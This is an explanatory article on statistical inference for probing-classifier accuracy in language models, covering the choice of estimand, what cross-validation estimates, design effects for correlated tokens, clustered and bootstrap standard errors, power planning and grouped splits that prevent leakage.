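# Statistical inference for probing classifier accuracy with few folds and dependent tokens

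## What does a probing classifier's accuracy estimate?

Researchers train a probing classifier, or probe, on a language model's internal activations to find out whether those activations carry some property of the text, such as each word's part of speech. They usually report the probe's accuracy, which is the percentage of test cases it classifies correctly. This percentage comes from a few hundred or a few thousand sentences, but it matters mostly for what it implies about sentences outside the study. Drawing that inference requires knowing which quantity the percentage estimates and how many independent observations it is based on, and neither is obvious for probes.

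### Tokens, activations and probes

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or piece of a word. The model computes a list of numbers for each token and revises that list at each layer. A token's list at a given layer is its activation vector, or hidden state. In the notation of *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026), a probing study of what models encode about the sounds of words, a text of |s| tokens yields |s| vectors at layer ℓ, each with d entries. In large models, d is in the thousands.

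Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, gives a formal definition. An original model f maps an input x to an output ŷ, and fₗ(x) denotes its representation of x at layer l. The probe is a second classifier, g, which maps fₗ(x) to a predicted property ẑ. Researchers train and test g on a probing dataset D_P, a set of inputs x with their true labels z, and report a performance measure

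PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P),

where D_O is the original model's own dataset. In Belinkov's example f classifies the sentiment of a text, and g predicts parts of speech from an intermediate layer of f. Because PERF has four arguments, a probe accuracy of 72% describes a classifier, a language model and two datasets jointly. A change in any of them can change the number.

Researchers have taken high probe accuracy as a sign that the information in the activations is of good quality, readable, or extractable, but Belinkov notes that they often don't define these terms. High accuracy does not imply that the language model uses the property to produce its output, because nothing in the training of the probe g depends on how the model f reaches its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, classes inferring use from accuracy as a mismatch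 between estimand and claim. An estimand is the exact quantity, in a stated population, that a number estimates. Here the estimand is how well a probe can decode a concept, while the claim is that the network computes it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also asks researchers to specify the estimand before they make the claim. Even a claim about decodability could refer to several estimands, and the usual way of measuring accuracy does not determine which one is meant.

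### Held-out accuracy and cross-validation

A classifier with many inputs can fit a small training set even if the inputs carry no signal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 labelled prompts, which would fit its training data perfectly even with meaningless labels. Researchers therefore report held-out accuracy, the accuracy on examples not used in training. The simplest way to measure it is with a single split. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), for example, randomly splits a dataset of 2,000 sentences into 1,600 for fitting the probe and 400 for testing it.

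A single split leaves most of the data untested. K-fold cross-validation uses all of it. The researcher divides the data into K parts, called folds, trains a probe on all folds but one, tests it on the fold left out, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. The cross-validated accuracy is the average over all n test results,

(1/n) · Σ aᵢ,

where aᵢ is 1 if the probe that did not train on example i classifies it correctly, and 0 if not. With K = 5, the most common choice along with 10, the procedure trains five probes, each on four fifths of the data.

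Take an invented study as a running example. A researcher has 200 sentences of 20 tokens each, 4,000 tokens in all, with a grammatical label on every token. The researcher divides the sentences into five folds of 40, so that each probe trains on 160 sentences and faces 800 test tokens. The probe classifies 72.0% of the 4,000 tokens correctly. A baseline, some simpler predictor tested on the same tokens, reaches 69.4%. The probe's advantage varies from fold to fold:

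| Fold | Advantage (percentage points) | Advantage (tokens out of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 28 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 32 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 20.8 |

The five advantages have a standard deviation of 1.19 points. The researcher can also compute an advantage for each sentence by subtracting the baseline's accuracy on the sentence's 20 tokens from the probe's. These 200 advantages have the same mean, 2.6 points, but a standard deviation of 12 points, because each token accounts for 5 points of a sentence's accuracy.

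### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

If the researcher collected 200 other sentences and repeated the whole study, the advantage would come out somewhat different from 2.6. The standard error measures how different: it is the standard deviation of an estimate over imagined repetitions of the study. For the mean of n independent observations with standard deviation s, a simple formula estimates it from one study alone:

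SE = s / √n.

In large samples, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals built this way should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, and the proportion that actually do is called the coverage. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, found that coverage can fall far below the stated level when the observations are cross-validation results.

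A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis, typically "there is no effect", were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *From Behavior to Mechanism* tests the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations. To estimate the accuracy expected under this hypothesis, the researchers shuffled the labels and reran the entire procedure 200 times for each layer. Their p-value calculation counts the real run along with the shuffled ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

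All three tools require a true value around which the estimate varies, and a definition of what would change if the study were repeated. The true value, or estimand, depends on whether a repetition would use only new test sentences or also a newly trained probe, and on whether the sentences would come from the same newspaper.

### The possible estimands

The narrowest candidate is the accuracy of one trained probe. Fix the weights of the probe, draw new sentences from the same population as the old ones, and ask what share of their tokens it would classify correctly. Another candidate is the accuracy of the probing procedure: draw a new training set of the same size, train a new probe on it, test that probe on new sentences, and average over all the training sets one might have drawn. Writing ĝ for the trained probe, the two are

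acc(ĝ) = P(ĝ classifies a new token correctly, given ĝ)

and

E[acc(ĝ)], the mean of acc(ĝ) over random training sets.

The accuracy of a single trained probe is random because it depends on which sentences were in the training set. The expected accuracy over training sets is constant once the population, the procedure and the training-set size are fixed. The statistical literature usually works with error, which is one minus accuracy, and its terms for these two quantities vary. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call them the risk and the expected risk in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, a large benchmark of interval methods. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish evaluating a model from evaluating an algorithm, and point out that researchers often claim a result about an algorithm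 based on a test of one model.

Broader estimands let more things vary.

| Estimand | Held fixed | Drawn afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one trained probe | Probe, language model, kind of text | Test sentences |
| Average accuracy of the probing procedure | Language model, kind of text, training-set size | Training and test sentences |
| Accuracy over new corpora | Language model | Corpora, and sentences within them |
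| Accuracy over new language models | Kind of text | Language models, and sentences |

Cross-validation within one corpus and one language model does not provide the repetition needed to estimate the quantities in the last two rows. Studies can be designed to estimate them. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* includes tests that train the probe on one grammatical phenomenon, such as words that need a negative context ("any", "ever"), and evaluate it on another, such as verb agreement. The accuracy in such a test estimates transfer between phenomena rather than accuracy on more sentences of the training kind, although both appear as percentages in results tables.

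Which of the first two rows matters depends on what the probe is for. Someone who plans to use a particular probe, for example to flag certain outputs of a deployed model, needs the accuracy of that probe. A researcher who writes that "layer 12 encodes part of speech" is making a claim about the procedure rather than one set of probe weights, because the claim would look much weaker if a different sample of 160 sentences had produced a probe with 60% accuracy.

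### What cross-validation tracks

The 72.0% in the invented study combines results from five different probes, so it is not the measured accuracy of any one probe. Many researchers would still quote it as the accuracy of a final probe trained on all 200 sentences. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proved that cross-validation does not support this interpretation in one important case.

Their theorem concerns ordinary least squares, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared errors. They assume that the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise of constant variance, and they measure error by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Under these assumptions, the cross-validation estimate is independent, conditional on the features, of the true error of the model fitted to the full data.

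The true error of the fitted model depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients. Adding a linear function of the features to the outcomes does not change the cross-validation estimate, because each refitted model's predictions shift by the same amount as the outcomes. The estimate therefore depends only on the residuals from the full linear fit. In this model the coefficients and the residuals are independent, a classical result, so the true error and the cross-validation estimate are also independent.

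Consequently, if two researchers have the same features but separate draws of the noise, the second researcher's cross-validation estimate is exactly as useful as the first researcher's own for learning the error of the first researcher's model.

Cross-validation tracks the average error over training sets. Bates and colleagues show this for the case in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations, n. The individual model's error then varies around the average with a variance of order 1/n, the same order as the variance of the cross-validation estimate, and in the limit the error and the estimate are uncorrelated. The estimate therefore has a larger mean squared error for the individual model than for the average. If the number of features stays fixed as n grows, the difference between the individual model's error and the average becomes negligible compared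 with the ordinary sampling error.

A typical probe is a logistic regression, often with a penalty on large weights, rather than a least-squares fit, and each of its predictions is either right or wrong. Bates and colleagues offer simulations for this case, but no theorem. With logistic regression, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the individual model's error was small, though larger than under least squares, and cross-validation was again slightly more precise for the average error over training sets. With ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the correlation rose with the strength of the penalty, to as much as 15%. On four datasets of 1,000 observations, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that some estimates were closer to the individual model's error and others to the average. The difference seemed to depend on the learning algorithm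 and perhaps the data, not on the resampling method. For a penalized logistic probe, cross-validated accuracy is therefore better supported as an estimate of the average over training sets than of the individual model's accuracy, but this has not been proved.

According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), the expected value of the cross-validation error is the average error over training sets of the reduced size, here 160 sentences rather than 200. Accuracy generally improves with more training data, so 72.0% probably slightly underestimates the average accuracy of a procedure that trains on all 200.

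An intermediate quantity is the average true accuracy of the five probes trained during cross-validation. Some of the theory of cross-validation intervals targets this average because it is mathematically convenient. In a least-squares simulation by Bates and colleagues, the cross-validation estimate had a correlation of 8.5% with the corresponding average error, and less than 1% with the error of the model fitted to all the data. The average is of limited interest in a probing study because the researcher usually discards the five probes.

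Researchers who need the accuracy of one particular probe can test it on a separate set of sentences instead of quoting the cross-validation average. This gives a valid estimate, but it may be noisy. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines such a test with results from many other random splits of the same data, weighting the two by how much the models from different splits seem to differ in true performance. In the paper's simulations with 150 observations, plain cross-validation did better than the single test when the test set was small, and worse when the test set was large and the training set small. The combined estimate was consistently about as good as the better of the two.

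### How far the data can support the average

Most probing claims concern the average accuracy over training sets, but Luo and Barber proved that this average is hard to test without further assumptions. They consider tests that treat the learning algorithm as a black box, running it on any datasets but using no information about how it works, and that must remain valid for every algorithm and population. The power of such a test, its chance of detecting that the algorithm really is good, has an upper limit that depends on N/n, where N is the amount of available data and n is the training-set size of interest.

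In the invented study, with sentences as the data points, this ratio is 200/160, or 1.25. Suppose the researcher wants to show at the 5% level that the procedure's average error is below one half, and the procedure actually never errs. Luo and Barber's bound then limits the power to at most about 13%. The power is this low because an unknown algorithm might work well on almost all training sets but fail badly whenever the set contains some rare kind of sentence, and 200 sentences are too few to rule this out.

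Nobody expects a logistic probe to behave like this, but the inference has to assume that it doesn't. This assumption is called stability: removing one training example should barely change the predictions. Luo and Barber show that if an algorithm is stable enough, the accuracy of each trained model lies close to the average, so a test of one model is also a test of the procedure. Assuming a weaker degree of stability does not raise the ceiling on the test's power at all. A simple probe with a strong penalty is easier to defend as stable than a large, flexible one, but linearity alone does not make a probe stable when it has 8,192 inputs and a few hundred training sentences.

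### Three sample sizes

Even with the estimand settled, the formula for the standard error needs a value for n, and the invented study offers three.

Papers often use the number of folds as the sample size. Five advantages with a standard deviation of 1.19 points then give a standard error of 1.19/√5, or 0.53 points. But the five results are not independent, because any two of the probes share 120 of their 160 training sentences. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* uses a t-test to compare repeated probing runs with runs on shuffled labels, and also requires the mean with real labels to be at least 5% higher. The sample size in this test is the number of runs, which a researcher can increase without collecting new sentences.

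If we treat sentences as the unit instead, the 200 advantages have a standard deviation of 12 points, so the standard error of their mean is 12/√200, or 0.85 points. This is more than 1.5 times the standard error from the folds, although both describe the same mean of 2.6 points, computed from the same 4,000 classifications. Sentences drawn separately from a large population are more plausibly independent than folds are, but their scores may still be dependent, because the same five probes produced all of them and each sentence was training data for four of the probes.

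The largest count is the number of tokens, 4,000. If the results on those tokens were independent, the probe's 72% accuracy, taken alone, would have a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 4,000), or 0.71 points, and a 95% interval from 70.6% to 73.4%. With only 200 independent results, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the interval would run from 65.8% to 78.2%. The narrower interval is right only if a mistake on one word of a sentence makes a mistake on the next word neither more nor less likely.

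## How much independent evidence do the tokens of a sentence provide?

For most probes, a mistake on one word makes a mistake on the next more likely. The 20 tokens of one sentence therefore carry less information about the probe's accuracy than 20 tokens from 20 different sentences, and a standard error of 0.71 points is too small. How much too small it is depends on how strongly the results within a sentence are correlated, which a researcher can estimate from the results already collected.

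### Why errors cluster within sentences

Attention passes information between tokens in a language model, so every activation vector includes some of the surrounding context. If the model encodes "saw" in "the old saw cuts well" as a verb, the vectors of nearby words can carry traces of the same error, though in a left-to-right model this affects only later words. Grammar also links the probe's predictions, so a probe that labels "saw" a verb will often label "cuts" a noun.

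The text and its labels can also cause errors to cluster within a sentence. A sentence from a chemistry paper may contain several words that were rare in the probe's training data. If a word occurs twice in a sentence, the probe may make the same mistake both times. An annotator who misunderstands a sentence may mislabel several of its words, and correct predictions on those words then count as errors.

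The standard error depends on the correlation between the scores of a sentence's tokens, where a score is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Tokens with very similar activation vectors can still have nearly independent scores. The correlation can even be negative. For example, if every sentence had exactly one hard word, all sentences would have about the same accuracy, and a sample of whole sentences would estimate accuracy more precisely than the same number of tokens drawn from different sentences.

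Pseudoreplication means counting correlated observations as if they were independent. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares it to a reading experiment in which all 40 observations come from one participant reading 40 sentences.

### The design effect

Suppose a test set has k sentences of m tokens each, or n = km tokens in total. Each token's score has variance σ², which is p(1 − p) for right-or-wrong scores, where p is the accuracy. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two tokens from the same sentence. We assume ρ is the same for every such pair and scores from different sentences are independent.

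The variance of the sum of one sentence's scores contains m variances, each equal to σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

Var(sentence total) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The variances of the k independent sentence totals add up. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the accuracy:

Var(accuracy) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent tokens. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would give the same precision.

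In the invented study, m is 20 and the probe's accuracy is 72%. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 4,000 tokens are then equivalent to about 833 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.71 to 1.56 percentage points.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.71 | 70.6% to 73.4% |
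| 0.05 | 1.95 | 2,051 | 0.99 | 70.1% to 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 833 | 1.56 | 69.0% to 75.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 3.17 | 65.8% to 78.2% |

The value 0.2 is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, used 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 responses provided about as much information as 407 independent responses.

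Adding sentences increases the effective sample size more than lengthening them does. If ρ stays at 0.2, doubling the length of the 200 sentences raises the effective sample size from 833 to 909, while doubling their number raises it to 1,667. With 200 sentences of any length, the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 1,000 here.

### Clustered standard errors

The derivation assumes equal sentence lengths and one value of ρ for all pairs of tokens. A clustered standard error needs neither assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests of language models in which several questions concern the same passage. Applied to probes, with uᵢ for the difference between token i's score and the overall accuracy, Miller's formula is

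clustered SE = √[ SE² + (1/n²) · Σ uᵢuⱼ ],

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tokens in the same sentence. When the probe gets both tokens of a pair right or both wrong, the product uᵢuⱼ is positive. When it gets only one right, the product is negative.

If ρ = 0, the positive and negative products cancel on average, leaving the ordinary standard error of 0.71 points. If ρ = 1, all tokens of a sentence have the same score, so uᵢuⱼ equals uᵢ². Each token then contributes its own square plus 19 equal products, which multiplies the variance by 20. The standard error becomes 3.17 points, the same as 200 independent observations would give.

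Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three tests. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, clustering by problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose by only 10%. The effect of clustering therefore has to be measured in each dataset.

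### Estimating the correlation

With equal sentence lengths, the researcher can estimate ρ from the spread of the sentence accuracies. If tokens were independent, the accuracies of 20-token sentences would have a standard deviation of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 20), or 10 points. If the observed standard deviation is 22 points instead, the design effect is the ratio of the variances, 22² to 10², or about 4.8. Solving 1 + 19ρ = 4.8 gives ρ = 0.2. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this variance ratio for repeated judgments by language models and sets it to one when it is lower. Another common method, analysis of variance, compares the variation between sentences with the variation within them.

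Either method can mislead if the researcher pools groups that the analysis keeps apart. In *Who Gets Named*, each prompt belonged to only one side of a comparison between languages. The design effect was 5.35 when computed on both sides pooled and 3.83 when computed within each side, because pooling counted the difference between the languages as variation between prompts.

Estimators of within-document correlation can disagree even on the same data. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) examined a program that finds names in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with 14,041 training sentences in 946 documents. Each sentence received a score, and Noonan asked how precisely a sample of sentences could locate the cutoff below which 90% of the scores fall. Analysis of variance gave a within-document correlation of 0.063, and an estimator based on the number of scores below the cutoff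 in each document gave 0.037. For samples of about 1,000 sentences in whole documents, these values imply effective sample sizes of 372 and 497, while repeated sampling gave 485.

The effective sample size also depended on the statistic being estimated. About 1,000 sentences in whole documents provided as much information as 217 independent sentences for estimating the median score, and as much as 621 for the 95th percentile. The correlation of a probe's confidence scores therefore cannot replace the correlation of its right-or-wrong scores. A researcher who needs only a standard error can avoid choosing an estimator by using the clustered formula. The estimate of ρ is still worth reporting with the number of clusters, because it helps others plan their studies.

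### The difference between two classifiers

Most probing claims concern a difference, such as the probe's 2.6-point advantage over the baseline in the invented study. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's on each token gives 1 if only the probe is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. This cancels the sentence difficulty shared by both classifiers, so the differences can have a different intraclass correlation from either classifier's scores.

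Suppose exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 15% of the tokens. The variance of the token differences is then 0.15 − 0.026², or 0.149. If tokens were independent, the mean difference in a 20-token sentence would have a standard deviation of √(0.149/20), or 8.6 points. The standard deviation in the study is 12 points, so the design effect is about 1.9 and ρ is about 0.05, even if each classifier's accuracy has a ρ of 0.2. The standard error of the difference is 0.85 points. A researcher who treated the two accuracies as unrelated, each with its own clustered standard error, would get 2.2 points.

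The differences between two probes can also be more correlated within sentences than their accuracies are. Two probes might make scattered mistakes in most sentences and differ only on questions, where one is better on nearly every word. Their differences would then cluster strongly by sentence, although their accuracies would not. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) accordingly defines ρ on the paired differences, as the share of their variance that lies between tasks. Miller's formula also works for differences if uᵢ is the difference on token i minus the mean difference.

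Pairing can make a small effect measurable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how far a language model moved towards harmful answers on 75 groups of prompts after one training step, either on insecure code or on the same code presented as teaching material. The results for the two conditions had a correlation of 0.99 across the groups. The difference was only about 7% of their shared level, but its 95% interval was far from zero.

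### Sentences of unequal length

Real sentences vary in length, which raises the question of what the average should weight. Pooling all tokens gives long sentences more influence, while averaging the sentence accuracies gives every sentence the same influence. These are different estimands. If half the sentences have 10 tokens and an accuracy of 80%, and the others have 30 tokens and an accuracy of 70%, the token-weighted accuracy is 72.5% and the sentence-weighted accuracy is 75%. In general,

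token-weighted − sentence-weighted = Cov(length, sentence accuracy) / mean length.

Token-weighted and sentence-weighted accuracy agree when sentence length and accuracy are uncorrelated. Otherwise they differ, and more data does not remove the difference. In a dataset of partial solutions to 500 questions, Noonan found that moving from equal weight per solution to equal weight per question lowered a proportion from 0.891 to 0.841. Token weighting suits a claim about words in running text, while sentence weighting suits a claim about how well the probe handles a typical sentence.

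Variation in sentence length also affects the design effect for token-weighted accuracy. Anglin, following Kish, accepts the average cluster size as a reasonable value for m. Noonan shows that this understates the variance when ρ is positive, and instead uses the size-biased mean Σm²/Σm, which gives long sentences more weight because they contain more pairs of tokens. With lengths of 10 and 30, this mean is 25 rather than 20, and the design effect at ρ = 0.2 is 5.8 rather than 4.8. In one very uneven case Noonan calculated, the plain average made the standard deviation 29% too small. The size-biased formula still assumes that length is unrelated to accuracy and that ρ is the same in all sentences. If either assumption is doubtful, the clustered standard error is safer.

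### Documents and repeated words

Clustering by sentence allows for any correlation within sentences but assumes none between them. This is reasonable if the researcher drew the sentences one by one from a large corpus. If the 200 sentences came from ten newspaper articles of 20 sentences each, the article is the better cluster, since sentences in the same article share a topic and a writer. Because each article would contain about 400 tokens, an average correlation of only 0.05 between two tokens of the same article would give a design effect of 1 + 399 × 0.05, or about 21.

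Word types are crossed with sentences rather than nested within them, because the same type, such as "that", appears in many sentences. If the probe often misclassifies "that", its errors will recur across sentences, and it may seem that no two sentences are independent. Whether this matters depends on how the researcher obtained the data. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Abadie and co-authors that whether to cluster depends on how researchers sample and assign units, not merely on whether correlation is present.

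If sentences are drawn at random, a new sample would contain "that" about as often as the old one. The word's difficulty is then a fixed feature of the population, and clustering by sentence is enough. But if a researcher picked 30 verbs, wrote many sentences around each, and wants to draw a conclusion about verbs in general, a repetition of the study would use other verbs. The verbs are therefore also a sample, and its size is only 30.

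Two methods can account for both sources of variation at once. Lin recommends a model with crossed random effects, which here estimates separate variances for sentences and verbs. Two-way clustering adds the variance clustered by sentence to the variance clustered by verb, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of sentence and verb because the sum includes it twice. Both methods need enough sentences and enough verbs, so having 10,000 sentences does not compensate for having only three verbs.

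### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling whole sentences rather than by using a formula. In the invented study, a program draws 200 sentences at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps all the tokens of each drawn sentence, with the results of both classifiers, and recomputes the advantage. After several thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the recomputed advantages estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% is a 95% confidence interval. The five trained probes stay the same, so the method does not measure how much the advantage would vary if they were trained on other sentences.

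Resampling individual tokens would break up the sentences and lose the correlation within them. In *Who Gets Named*, resampling individual responses instead of whole prompts made the intervals about a third too narrow.

For plain accuracy, Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary because the clustered formula serves the same purpose. The bootstrap is more useful for measures such as F1, which combines two kinds of error and has no simple standard error. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) favors the bootstrap over the design effect, arguing that the design effect is a rule of thumb for a variance, whereas the bootstrap reproduces the statistic's sampling distribution. With 200 sentences, the formula and the bootstrap should give similar results for accuracy.

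The hierarchical bootstrap draws sentences and then draws tokens within each drawn sentence. In principle this is too cautious, because a sentence's observed accuracy already contains the random variation of its tokens and the second draw adds that variation again. But Anglin found it useful in small samples. Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% accuracy and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1 among texts by the same person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, nominal 95% intervals had 91.7% coverage with the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% with the hierarchical bootstrap. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were too wide. The extra variation seems to offset an underestimate that comes from having few clusters, but the two may not match in another dataset.

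### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors need many clusters to be reliable. With few, they tend to be too small, because the same clusters determine both the mean and the deviations from it. The multiplier 1.96 is also too small, since it does not account for the uncertainty in the standard error. A t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one gives multipliers of 1.97 for 200 clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.78 for five. In the example with ten articles, the 95% interval for the accuracy would run from 64.6% to 79.4%, more than twice the width of the interval with 200 independent sentences and ρ = 0.2.

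There is no agreed minimum number of clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a threshold of about 50 and report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Lin mentions 20 as a common rule but adds that the number needed depends on ρ, how evenly the observations are spread over the clusters, and the type of outcome.

Several corrections are available:

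- **Adjusted effective sample size.** Anglin multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier for the number of clusters, and puts the result into an interval formula designed for proportions, such as Wilson's. In the simulation with 20 people, this raised the coverage of a similar interval, Agresti and Coull's, from 93.0% to 94.7%.
- **CR2 standard errors.** These rescale the deviations in each cluster to undo the downward bias. Researchers combine them with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, which they calculate from the data and which can be far lower than the number of clusters when a few clusters dominate.
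- **The wild cluster bootstrap.** A program imposes the null hypothesis, multiplies all deviations in a cluster by the same random sign, and recomputes the test statistic many times to see how large it becomes by chance.

Lin recommends the CR2 method and the wild bootstrap as checks on the conventional result. The econometric guide *Cluster-Robust Inference (2022)* cites much of the specialist literature on them. None of these corrections can supply missing information, and Lin considers every method unreliable with fewer than five independent clusters and advises researchers to treat the results as descriptive in that case.

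*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) documents an extreme case. The project aimed to train a classifier to judge the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. Its evaluation set had 17,942 rows, but a program had generated all of them from nine sentences by adding different openings, time expressions and closing lines. One sentence accounted for half of the rows. At an accuracy of 72%, treating the rows as independent would give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. But if a classifier treats all versions of a sentence alike, the effective sample size, n²/Σm², is less than four, where n is the total number of rows and m is the number generated from each sentence.

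Resampling the rows would show how the accuracy might change with other versions of the same nine sentences. Bayizere's evaluation program instead resamples sentences, and reports no result when there are too few. On this set, it reported none of the 38 results it was supposed to produce. Bayizere calculated that at least 710 distinct sentences are needed to show that accuracy exceeds 82% when it is really 86%.

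Probing datasets generated from templates can have the same weakness. But Bayizere notes that variants do add information if they change the syntax or content of a sentence, or if they change its wording and the classifier has to recognize that wording. Researchers still have to estimate how much information these variants add.

### Planning the number of sentences

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, offered an early method for deciding how much data a probing study needs. The researcher compares two probes in a pilot study and takes half of the difference in accuracy as the tolerable error. A generalization bound, which limits how far a trained probe can fall short of the best possible probe of its type, then gives the required number of training examples n:

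tolerable error = √[ 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n ].

Here |F| is the number of probes that the computer can represent, and δ, set to 10⁻⁸, is the probability that the bound fails. For a difference of 13.1 points between the language model BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text, the method's recommended training set size is 22,263 examples.

This recommendation is based on a miscount. A probe with 768 inputs has 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values. Zhu and colleagues multiply these two numbers to obtain |F|, but the number of possible combinations is 2³² raised to the power 769. With that value, the bound would require nearly eight million examples, so the published recommendations are not guarantees.

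Their simulations, which repeatedly drew parts of the test data and counted how often a paired test found a significant difference, provide better evidence. With 256 test sentences, the test had at least 80% power to distinguish BERT from its damaged copy. For recognizing a sentence's tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to distinguish BERT from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, but 4,096 were enough. Each sentence in these tasks has a single label, so treating the labels as independent is plausible. For token labels, the simulation should draw whole sentences.

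Miller's later planning formulas include versions for clustered data. When the sentence is the unit of analysis, the calculation is short. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. For 80% of estimates to do so, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. The smallest difference that k sentences can detect with 80% power is therefore

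2.80 · s / √k,

where s is the standard deviation of the per-sentence differences. In the invented study s is 12 points, so 200 sentences can detect a difference of about 2.4 points. Detecting one point requires (2.80 × 12 / 1)², or about 1,130 sentences. The target should be the smallest difference that would matter to the research question. Calculating power from the difference just observed adds nothing to the p-value, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* points out.

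If labelling is expensive, the researcher can also choose how many tokens to label in each sentence. With the variance and correlation of the token differences calculated above, and assuming that they stay the same, the requirements for detecting a one-point difference are:

| Labelled tokens per sentence | Sentences needed | Labelled tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,800 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 1,130 | 22,600 |
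| 40 | 850 | 34,000 |

Labelling a few randomly chosen tokens in each of many sentences requires the fewest labels. Labelling every token reduces the number of sentences needed, but at least about 570 are required however many tokens are labelled in each.

These figures assume that the true difference stays the same as the number of sentences grows. But in five-fold cross-validation with 1,130 sentences, each probe trains on 904 sentences instead of 160, which may increase or reduce its advantage over the baseline. A pilot study can therefore predict the precision of the larger study better than the size of the difference.

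## How should tokens be divided into folds?

When test tokens resemble training tokens, the probe can classify a test token by its similarity to a token whose label it has already learned. This problem, called leakage, biases the accuracy itself. The design effect and clustered standard errors do not correct this bias, because they account only for the precision lost when test tokens resemble one another.

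Suppose the researcher in the invented study had randomly divided the 4,000 tokens into folds, instead of the 200 sentences. For a typical test token, about 15 of the 19 other tokens in its sentence would be in the training set. The result would estimate how well the probe labels the remaining words of sentences it has mostly seen, but the researcher's claim is about new sentences. If the accuracy is 78% for the remaining words and 72% for new sentences, any confidence interval will center on about 78%, and adding tokens will only make it narrower. The researcher can correct this only by changing the split.

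### Building a grouped split

A grouped split prevents leakage by keeping all related tokens in the same fold. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the group, such as the sentence, and give every token the identifier of its group.
2. Merge groups that share material. If sentence A nearly repeats sentence B, and B nearly repeats C, all three form one group.
3. Distribute whole groups over the folds. A stratified version also keeps the proportions of the labels similar: a program takes the groups one at a time and puts each into the fold where it leaves the labels most evenly spread.
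4. Fit everything on the training folds alone, including the scaling of the activations and the strength of the penalty. If an inner cross-validation selects the penalty, it needs grouped folds too.
5. Check that no group appears in two folds, and search for identical activation vectors in different folds.

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) used five folds of 19 or 20 tasks each and kept all steps and conditions of a task in the same fold. It used the same fold assignment for all three language models, so differences between the models could not come from different splits. For some steps, the training folds contained too few tasks or only one of the two labels, so the paper had to substitute a probe trained on all steps pooled.

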